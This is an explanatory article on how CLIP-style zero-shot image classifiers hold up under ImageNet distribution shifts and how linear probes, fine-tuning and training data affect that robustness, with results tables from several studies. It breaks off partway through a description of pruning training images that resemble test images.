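# Zero-shot classifiers under distribution shift, and what adaptation does to their robustness

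## Zero-shot classifiers, distribution shift and adaptation

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a list. For most of the 2010s, researchers built classifiers by training a neural network on images that people had labelled by hand. The standard collection, ImageNet, had 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus a validation set of 50,000 images for testing. A network trained this way can only assign an image to one of those 1,000 classes. Its accuracy also drops, sometimes steeply, when the test images come from a different source or show the same objects in a different style.

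CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images with captions instead of class labels. To use it as a classifier, a user lists the class names, and the model compares each image with each name. Such a classifier is called "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled images. Zero-shot classifiers keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than ordinary ImageNet networks do. Users can train the model further on labelled examples to make it more accurate on a particular task, but part of this advantage then often disappears. The size of the loss, and whether there is one at all, depends on what is measured.

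### Contrastive pretraining

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, which roughly balanced the subjects.

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder (a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, two common designs for image networks) turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder (a Transformer, the design behind most language models) does the same for a caption. A linear projection after each encoder maps the two lists to vectors with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales these vectors to length 1, and the results are called embeddings. The dot product of two embeddings is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point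 the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of the i-th image and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\kappa\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\kappa\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\kappa\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

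The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i among the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i among the N images. The loss is called "contrastive" because lowering it pulls matched pairs together and pushes unmatched pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 matched pairs, so each batch also contains about 1.07 billion unmatched pairs. A model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

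The factor κ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities. It starts at about 14, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training otherwise became unstable.

They had first tried the more obvious approach of training the model to write out the caption. A Transformer trained this way learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive loss made learning another four times more efficient. Picking the right caption out of a batch is easier than reproducing its exact wording, and it evidently teaches the image encoder enough.

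The result, before any task-specific training, is the base model. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three Vision Transformers of different sizes as base models. Their best was ViT-L/14@336px, a large Vision Transformer trained for one extra pass over the data at a higher image resolution.

### The zero-shot head

Pretraining gives a model that can judge how well a text fits an image. Classification needs nothing more. For each class, one puts the class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}", runs the sentence through the text encoder and keeps the embedding. With k classes and embeddings of length d, the k vectors side by side form a matrix $W$ with d rows and k columns. This matrix is the zero-shot head. If $g(x)$ is the embedding of image x, the class scores are

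$$f(x) = g(x)^{\top}W$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The text encoder has to run only once per list of classes, since the program can store $W$ and reuse it for every image.

Suppose the classes are "wolf", "husky" and "fox", and an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with the three prompts. At a scale of 100 the scores become 28, 25 and 20. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Only the differences count, so one can subtract 28 from every score first:

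$$e^{0}=1,\qquad e^{-3}\approx 0.0498,\qquad e^{-8}\approx 0.0003$$

The sum is about 1.050, so the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. A cosine gap of 0.03 therefore gives odds of twenty to one. At the scale of about 14 used at the start of training, the same three cosines would give roughly 51%, 33% and 16%. The scale changes the confidence but not the ranking, so it does not affect accuracy. The probabilities also cover only the listed classes, so the classifier would still divide 100% among wolf, husky and fox if given a photograph of a teapot.

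The wording of the template affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog. Captions on the web are also usually sentences and rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names.

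Averaging over several prompts added another 3.5 points. They wrote 80 templates for ImageNet ("a photo of a big {label}", "a photo of a small {label}" and so on), filled in each class name and averaged the 80 resulting text embeddings into one vector per class. The dot product of an image embedding with an average of vectors equals the average of its dot products with each of them, so apart from a rescaling of each class vector, the averaged head scores an image by its mean similarity to 80 descriptions. The peculiarities of any one phrasing therefore have little effect. The head stays the same size, and classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

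Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for datasets that the model was not trained on. The term can mislead because in older computer vision work it meant object categories that the model had not seen in training, and CLIP's 400 million training pairs certainly include captioned pictures of dogs. A zero-shot CLIP classifier is one that was not trained on the task's labelled training set.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

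A classifier's test score estimates how well it will do on new images from the same source. Under distribution shift, the new images differ systematically from that source, such as when they come from other cameras or countries, or are drawings instead of photographs. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) call the distribution a model is adapted to the reference distribution, and the other one the shifted distribution. They avoid the more common terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" because a zero-shot model has not trained on the reference data either. Accuracy on the two distributions is called reference accuracy and shifted accuracy.

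*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into two kinds. A synthetic shift modifies existing images. For example, ImageNet-C applies 19 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at increasing severity, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). A natural shift uses unmodified images collected in a different way or from a different place. Five natural shifts recur in the literature on CLIP, and all reuse ImageNet's classes.

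- ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which is the sort of image that ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave out.
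- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, contains sketch-like images and matches the validation set in its categories and its size.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural images from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified.

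ImageNetV2 was meant to differ least from the original ImageNet, but its results were the most surprising of these test sets. Recht and colleagues collected images from the same photo site and period as the original and copied its labelling instructions. Every model they tested still lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so they attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to a decade of tuning on the old test set.

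Synthetic shifts are easier to produce and more exact than natural ones, but robustness to them does not reliably predict robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that doing better than expected on corrupted images was only weakly correlated with doing better than expected on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24). For adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to fool the model, the correlation was about zero. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with the general conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 on synthetically distorted images, and its error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2% while its error on ordinary images of the same 200 classes stayed near 8%. Taori and colleagues then added these models to their own collection and confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet the models did no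 better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Both groups seem to be right about their own test sets, since training on distorted textures helps with images whose textures are unusual. These results are a reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on a single shift.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted images alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that improves in general will improve on shifted images too. In their example, one model scores 80% on the reference test and 75% on shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

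Recht and colleagues had already noticed how regular this is. Across the ImageNet models they tested, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original test, so that a model at 76% on the old images could expect about 64% on the new ones. Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues propose, is whatever a model achieves beyond such an expectation:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f))$$

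Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with reference accuracy x would have. Ordinary means trained on the standard ImageNet training set alone, with no technique meant to increase robustness; the collection has 78 such models. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert both accuracies of each model with the logit function, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a straight line through the converted points. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

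$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)+b$$

and converting back gives β as a percentage. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range. Going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70 on it, and going from 50% to 51% a step of only 0.04, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest. The practical reason for the choice was that it gave the straightest lines.

A single line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the shifted test set fits nearly perfectly for ImageNetV2 and very well for ObjectNet, but it does not fit ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. Effective robustness figures for ImageNet-A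 depend heavily on where those lines meet.

Their second measure, relative robustness, compares a model with its own earlier self. If f′ is the model after some intervention and f the model before it, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f')-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

Fine-tuning can raise a zero-shot classifier's shifted accuracy while shrinking its lead over ordinary models with the same reference accuracy. In an invented example, the ordinary models lie on a line with a = 0.69 and b = −1.00, so an ordinary model at 76% on the reference test has an expected shifted accuracy of 45%, and one at 85% has 55%. A zero-shot classifier scores 76% on the reference test and 60% on the shifted test, and after fine-tuning it scores 85% and 62%.

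| | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 62% | 55% | 7 points |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the shifted images by 2 points, so the model's relative robustness is +2. Its effective robustness fell from 15 points to 7, because an ordinary model that climbed from 76% to 85% would have gained 10 points on the shifted images. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images, but most of its new skill does not carry over to other images. If it had scored 58% on the shifted images instead of 62%, both measures would have fallen, and the original model would have been the better choice for those images.

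Effective robustness can also be positive when relative robustness is negative. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Among the ResNet-50 models, the average relative robustness of that training was −8.5. The training had made the models worse on both ordinary and difficult frames, but somewhat less so on the difficult ones. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful intervention be positive on both measures.

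Zero-shot CLIP is far more accurate under distribution shift than ordinary models with the same accuracy on the reference test. The size of the gap depends on which reference test and baseline models are used, and ImageNet is not the obvious reference test for a model trained on web data.

### Forms of adaptation

Adaptation is any further training of a base model for a task. Its forms differ in which parameters they change. In $f(x)=g(x)^{\top}W$, training can change the image encoder $g$, the head $W$, or both.

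A linear probe changes only $W$ and leaves the image encoder frozen. It uses labelled training images to learn class vectors that separate the encoder's embeddings well. With embeddings of length 512 and 1,000 classes, $W$ has 512,000 weights. The zero-shot head has the same shape, so the two classifiers differ only in whether their class vectors come from written class names or labelled images. Any difference in robustness must come from these vectors, because both classifiers use the same features.

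Full fine-tuning changes every weight of the image encoder and the head. Wortsman and colleagues describe a version that minimises the usual classification loss on the labelled images plus a regulariser, a term that penalises something unwanted, such as large weights. Training does not use the text encoder after it has supplied the zero-shot head. Because full fine-tuning can change the features themselves, it has the most room both to improve performance on the reference data and to damage whatever made the base model robust.

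Prompt learning keeps both encoders frozen. It replaces hand-written words such as "a photo of a" with a few vectors, which the text encoder receives before the class name. Training can adjust these vectors freely, but it can change the head only in ways that the frozen text encoder can produce. Sixteen vectors of length 512 contain 8,192 trainable numbers.

Small added modules also keep the original weights. An adapter is a small network that corrects the output of a frozen layer or of a whole encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 parameters while 589,824 stay frozen. Training so few parameters can still have a large effect, because a correction inside an encoder alters every embedding it produces.

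The adaptation method also affects how well a model can recognise classes outside the training data. Neither ρ nor τ measures this loss, because the ImageNet shifts contain only ImageNet classes. The base model can be used with any list of class names. A linear probe can recognise only the classes it was trained on, because it has one column for each. After full fine-tuning, a user can still build a head from the text embeddings of new names, but those embeddings were trained to match the original image encoder and may no longer align with the fine-tuned one. Learned prompts can be used unchanged with new names, though their vectors were optimised for the training classes.

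## CLIP on seven ImageNet shifts, before and after supervised training

An ImageNet classifier can score well by learning patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs. For instance, if most training pictures of a certain fish show somebody holding it, the network may learn to identify the fish by the person's fingers. Such a spurious correlation helps on ImageNet's own test images but causes errors elsewhere. Radford and colleagues expected zero-shot classifiers to suffer less from this, because a model that has not trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns peculiar to it. It can still rely on a spurious correlation that its web data and the test images share.

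Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts from the study by Taori and colleagues. Five are the ImageNet shifts already described. The other two, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, consist of video frames. Each has one score for classifying single frames and another that also requires correct answers on similar frames up to ten steps before and after, and Radford and colleagues averaged the two. The comparison models, from the same study, were ordinary ImageNet networks, networks with some technique meant to increase robustness, and networks trained on extra data. Nearly all had trained on ImageNet at some stage. Several shifts cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so Radford and colleagues compared average accuracy on the shifts with accuracy on the same classes of ImageNet.

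All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. They reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. For example, an ordinary model might score 90% on ImageNet and 50% on shifted images, a gap of 40 points. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy and a 75% smaller gap would score 80% on the shifted images.

### A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy

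The clearest evidence is a comparison between the best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, although the CLIP model was not trained on its labels.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
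| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Effective robustness is normally measured from a fitted baseline β, but here the baseline cancels. Write C for CLIP and R for the ResNet-101. Then

$$\rho(C)-\rho(R)=\big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(C)-\beta(76.2)\big]-\big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(R)-\beta(76.2)\big]=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(C)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(R)$$

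The last column is therefore the difference in effective robustness between CLIP and the ResNet-101, whichever baseline one fits. It equals CLIP's own effective robustness only where the ResNet-101 lies on that baseline, which it roughly does on ImageNetV2, according to the trend that Recht and colleagues found.

CLIP's advantage varies widely. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch contain all 1,000 classes, so their scores can be compared directly with the 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP's drop from that score is about half the ResNet-101's on ImageNetV2 (6.1 points against 11.9) and about a third of it on ImageNet-Sketch (16 points against 51). CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R is higher than its ImageNet score mainly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.

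The 74-point difference between CLIP and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage. The test set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection works against ResNet-101, which is a deeper version of the same model, whereas the images were not selected for CLIP's mistakes.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ResNet-101 scores 53.1% on Youtube-BB and 62.8% on ImageNet-Vid, the two video shifts. A smaller CLIP model, with a ResNet-101 as its image encoder, scores 61.8% and 71.3%. This CLIP model reaches only 62.3% on ImageNet, so its lead of more than eight points on each shift understates its advantage over an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

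### A linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels

Radford and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the features of the best CLIP model, using logistic regression and the full ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which matched the best result of 2018. They estimated that the field had taken about three years to make that much progress. Average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly.

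The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original zero-shot classifier. The last column comes from a separate experiment with class names, which used no labelled images.

| Test set | Linear classifier trained on ImageNet | Class names suited to each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 | 0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 | 0 |
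| ObjectNet | −3.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 | 0 |
| ImageNet-Vid | −0.5 | +8.3 |
| Youtube-BB | +0.6 | +26.9 |
| Mean of the seven shifts | −1.0 | +5.4 |

Relative robustness was therefore about −1 on average, a small loss. Effective robustness fell much more, because the baseline rose with ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that the linear classifier had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models. The features were unchanged, so the loss came entirely from the new class vectors.

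OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, explains the robustness gap by comparing an ImageNet network to a student who prepares for an exam using only past years' questions. The linear classifier tested this idea by letting CLIP "study" for ImageNet. The results mostly fit the comparison. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which consists of new images, so the classifier did learn something that carries over to photographs it had not seen. But what it learned was useful only for photographs collected and labelled in almost the same way as ImageNet's.

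Classifiers trained on fewer labels fall between the zero-shot and fully supervised ones. Radford and colleagues trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. These few-shot classifiers had higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank as the number of images grew and had mostly disappeared with the full training set.

With 16 images per class, or 16,000 in all, the few-shot classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot one, which relies on written class names instead of labeled images, but it was clearly less accurate on the shifted images. This is another comparison at equal ImageNet accuracy, and this time both classifiers use the same image encoder. The baseline rises with ImageNet accuracy, but here it is about the same for both classifiers, so it can't explain the loss of robustness.

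### Class names suited to each dataset

Some of CLIP's possible advantage has little to do with how it processes images. Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid use broader categories than ImageNet. To score an ImageNet model on a broad category, Taori and colleagues took the model's highest score among the ImageNet classes in that category. This works badly for some categories. ImageNet has no general class for people, so the score for "person" in Youtube-BB comes from the classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers.

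With CLIP, a user can avoid this workaround by building a new zero-shot head from the dataset's own class names. Doing so raised accuracy by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid. ObjectNet gained 2.3 points, although its designers had meant its classes to match ImageNet's closely.

Average effective robustness rose by about 5 points, almost all of it from the two video sets. The gain helps anyone classifying video frames, but it comes from correcting a mismatch between lists of classes. The image encoder did not get better at recognising unfamiliar images. CLIP's lead on the other shifts does not depend on this correction, because the new class names changed nothing on four of them and added only 2.3 points on ObjectNet, where the lead is 39.7 points.

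### Possible causes and overlapping images

Radford and colleagues did not conclude that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap. CLIP also had a far larger and more varied training set than the ResNet-101, and it learned from text. Either difference could make a model more robust, whether or not it was later fine-tuned. The two models in the matched comparison also have different architectures.

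The linear classifier narrows the question a little, because it holds the pretraining fixed and changes only the last step. Even so, Radford and colleagues said they could not tell with confidence whether its 9.2-point gain came from spurious correlations, whether the pattern was specific to CLIP and these test sets, or whether fine-tuning the whole network would have the same effect. Other groups had also pretrained models on large datasets, but they usually released them only after fine-tuning on ImageNet, so outsiders could not compare the models before and after. Later researchers looked for the cause by retraining CLIP on controlled data.

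CLIP might also have seen some of the test images during pretraining. To check, Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on each test set, inspected the closest matches by hand and chose a similarity threshold for each dataset. They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the images that had no near-duplicate in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2% of a test set, and overlap seldom changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

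Wang and colleagues object that this check assumes the duplicated images are otherwise typical of the test set. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they removed every test image that closely resembled one in YFCC100M, a public photograph collection that supplied part of that data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic shift that changes image textures. They take this as a sign that overlap accounts for part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

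The evidence for that is limited. Removing the test images that most resemble ordinary web photographs probably leaves the odder and harder ones, so accuracy would fall even if the model had memorised nothing. ImageNetV2 is also the shift on which CLIP's advantage is smallest, so an effect there is weak evidence about its 35-point advantage on ImageNet-Sketch. Overlap also cannot explain why the linear classifier did worse on four of the shifts, because it used the same pretrained encoder as the zero-shot classifier.

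### Synthetic corruptions

CLIP's advantage does not extend to the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues compared smaller CLIP models with ImageNet models of the same type. They tested the models on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

| Image encoder | ImageNet model: ImageNet | ImageNet model: ImageNet-C | CLIP: ImageNet | CLIP: ImageNet-C |
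|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.2% | 59.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 68.4% | 43.9% |

CLIP scores 10 to 16 points lower on the corrupted images in every row, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant drop in robustness. But CLIP is also 15 to 16 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images, and a less accurate model should do worse on corrupted ones too. Wang and colleagues also call the effective robustness of the two groups comparable. The figures support the claim that CLIP has no clear advantage on ImageNet-C, but not that it is especially fragile there.

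Even the weaker claim depends on which model CLIP is compared with. CLIP's ViT-B/16 appears more robust than the ordinary ResNet-101, but not more robust than the ordinary ViT-B/32. It matches the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-C despite having nine points lower ImageNet accuracy, whereas the ordinary ViT-B/32 is about ten points better than CLIP on clean images and seven points better on corrupted ones. Vision Transformers seem to handle these corruptions better in general, so a comparison across architectures can credit CLIP with robustness that comes from the architecture.

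The CLIP ResNet-50 trails its ordinary counterpart by 12.5 points on ImageNet-C but leads it by 25 points on ImageNet-R, a natural shift (60.5% against 35.1%). Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained few images with artificial distortions like those in ImageNet-C, whereas the web has plenty of drawings and toys. They did not test this directly. Later benchmarks have added other kinds of distortion.

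Adding misleading text to images is one modification that does hurt CLIP far more than ordinary models, because training on captioned web images also teaches CLIP to read. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet validation image. The ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 68.7% of the images correctly, while its CLIP counterpart classified 22.6% correctly and chose the printed class 40.4% of the time.

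### Zero-shot scores in 2025

Zero-shot accuracy has risen considerably since 2021. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of models from Meta and compared them with SigLIP 2, a family from Google. Meta trained its models contrastively, as OpenAI trained CLIP, but on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. Meta measured some of the SigLIP 2 scores itself. In the table below, the scores for CLIP with a linear classifier are CLIP's zero-shot scores plus the changes reported above. All other rows are zero-shot.

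| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| CLIP with linear classifier | 85.4% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 78.2% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 68.9% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 78.4% | 71.7% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
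| Perception Encoder L | 83.5% | 77.9% | 95.2% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0% | 79.8% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

Perception Encoder G, the largest of Meta's models, reaches 85.4% on ImageNet without training on its labels, the same accuracy CLIP reached after training on them. Because their ImageNet accuracy is equal, both models have the same baseline, and the two rows can be compared directly. The newer model is 4.3 points better on ImageNetV2 and between 12 and 20 points better on the other four shifts. High ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy on shifted images. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to avoiding ImageNet labels, because the newer model is also about six times larger and was trained on far more data.

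Progress has been uneven across the shifts. On ImageNet-Sketch, the gap to ImageNet accuracy fell from 16 points for the best CLIP model to about 9 for Perception Encoder G. On ImageNetV2, the gap fell only from 6.1 points to 5.2. Accuracy on ImageNet-R is close to its ceiling, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

Models with similar ImageNet accuracy differ most on ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 B/16 and Perception Encoder B both slightly beat the 2021 CLIP model on ImageNet but trail it by 22 and 15 points on ImageNet-A. They are much smaller and take 224×224-pixel images instead of 336×336, and either difference could matter for such difficult images. Developers now also use these test sets to judge their training methods. *Perception Encoder*, for example, reports how accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A changed as Meta added more captioned videos. A high score on the five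 shifts in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images than the same score would have been in 2021.

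## Retraining CLIP on controlled data to find the source of its robustness

To separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness, researchers had to train new models that differed in only one respect. Because CLIP's training data is private, they used public data and mostly smaller models. Their results therefore apply more to CLIP as a training method than to OpenAI's models.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the training distribution (the kinds of images and their proportions), the captions used in training, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

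Dataset size was the easiest explanation to rule out. Training an ImageNet model on a random subset of its usual data lowers its accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images, but in the proportion the baseline predicts, so its effective robustness stays the same. Taori and colleagues found that most of the strong models with positive effective robustness had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but other models with extra data showed no gain. Extra data usually comes from a new source, so the source may matter more than the amount.

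### The same images with captions and with labels

Isolating the effect of captions requires images that have both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, from ImageNet itself. An old release of ImageNet lists the web address of every image, and many of the addresses lead to the photo-sharing site Flickr, which still had the title, description and tags that the photographer had written. After removing duplicates, profane text and images outside the standard training set, they had 463,622 images. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases.

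They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the captions, and the same image encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the labels. The model trained on labels was much more accurate, so comparing the two directly would be unfair. They therefore also trained classifiers on subsets of the labelled images, which lowered their accuracy and made them a better match for the CLIP model.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
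|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

On ImageNet, the caption-trained model falls between the two smaller label-trained models. If captions made models much more robust, the caption-trained model should clearly beat both on the shifted images. It does so by a visible margin only on ObjectNet, where it leads the better one by 1.2 points, and it is worse than both on ImageNet-Sketch.

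A more accurate model provides stronger evidence. When Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with template captions containing the class name, and varied the training images more, the CLIP model reached 59.0% on ImageNet, close to the 59.9% of OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. On ImageNet-R, however, the model trained on ImageNet's images scores 18.3% and OpenAI's scores 60.5%. Both models learned from text with the contrastive loss, so the training data is the most likely explanation for the gap.

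The data includes text as well as images, and OpenAI's 400 million captions are far more varied than a template. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions with OpenAI's finished text encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder frozen, but effective robustness did not improve, so what the text encoder had learned from those captions did not make up for the narrow range of images.

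Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, using varied images and almost no language. YFCC-15M is a public set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it show effective robustness. They started from a model trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then took labels from the captions with a plain text search for ImageNet class names. About 1.7 million images matched exactly one class, and they used these to fine-tune the model as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

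Neither of the remaining two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, explained CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different templates, synonyms and random words, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images without text showed little or no effective robustness.

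Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They think language helps indirectly, because captions allow training on varied images without paying people to label them consistently. Their evidence against a large direct effect of language is good at the scale they tested, but experiments with 15 million images can't rule out an effect that appears only at 400 million. They also don't establish which property of the distribution matters. The model might learn features from varied images that work on unfamiliar ones, or the training set might contain images like those in the tests.

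### Removing images that resemble the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data resembles the test sets. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training data, classifying 35% correctly when they had no close match there and up to 69% when they had a near-duplicate.

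This correlation does not establish causation, since a sketch with many close matches may also show a common object in a common pose. So they removed the similar images and retrained CLIP.

Their pruning rule uses ImageNet as the standard for how similar a training image may be. Let $s(x,t)$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a training image x and a test image t, as computed by an existing CLIP model. They remove x from the LAION data if, for at least one test image t,

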